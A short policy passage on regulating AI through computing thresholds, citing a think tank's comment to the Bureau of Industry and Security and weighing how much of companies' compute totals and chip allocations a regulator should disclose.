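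*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds. One weakness of such thresholds is that a better model doesn't always take more computing to train. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to find the most capable models, but not for one meant only to measure how much computing companies have.

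Companies also have a weaker case for keeping their total computing power secret than for keeping secret how they use it. Satellite images already allow rough estimates of the largest sites, and SpaceX and OpenAI have chosen to publish some figures. How a company divides its chips between research and customers is more sensitive because it reveals the company's plans. A regulator could reduce the harm by publishing only rounded percentages, after a year's delay.
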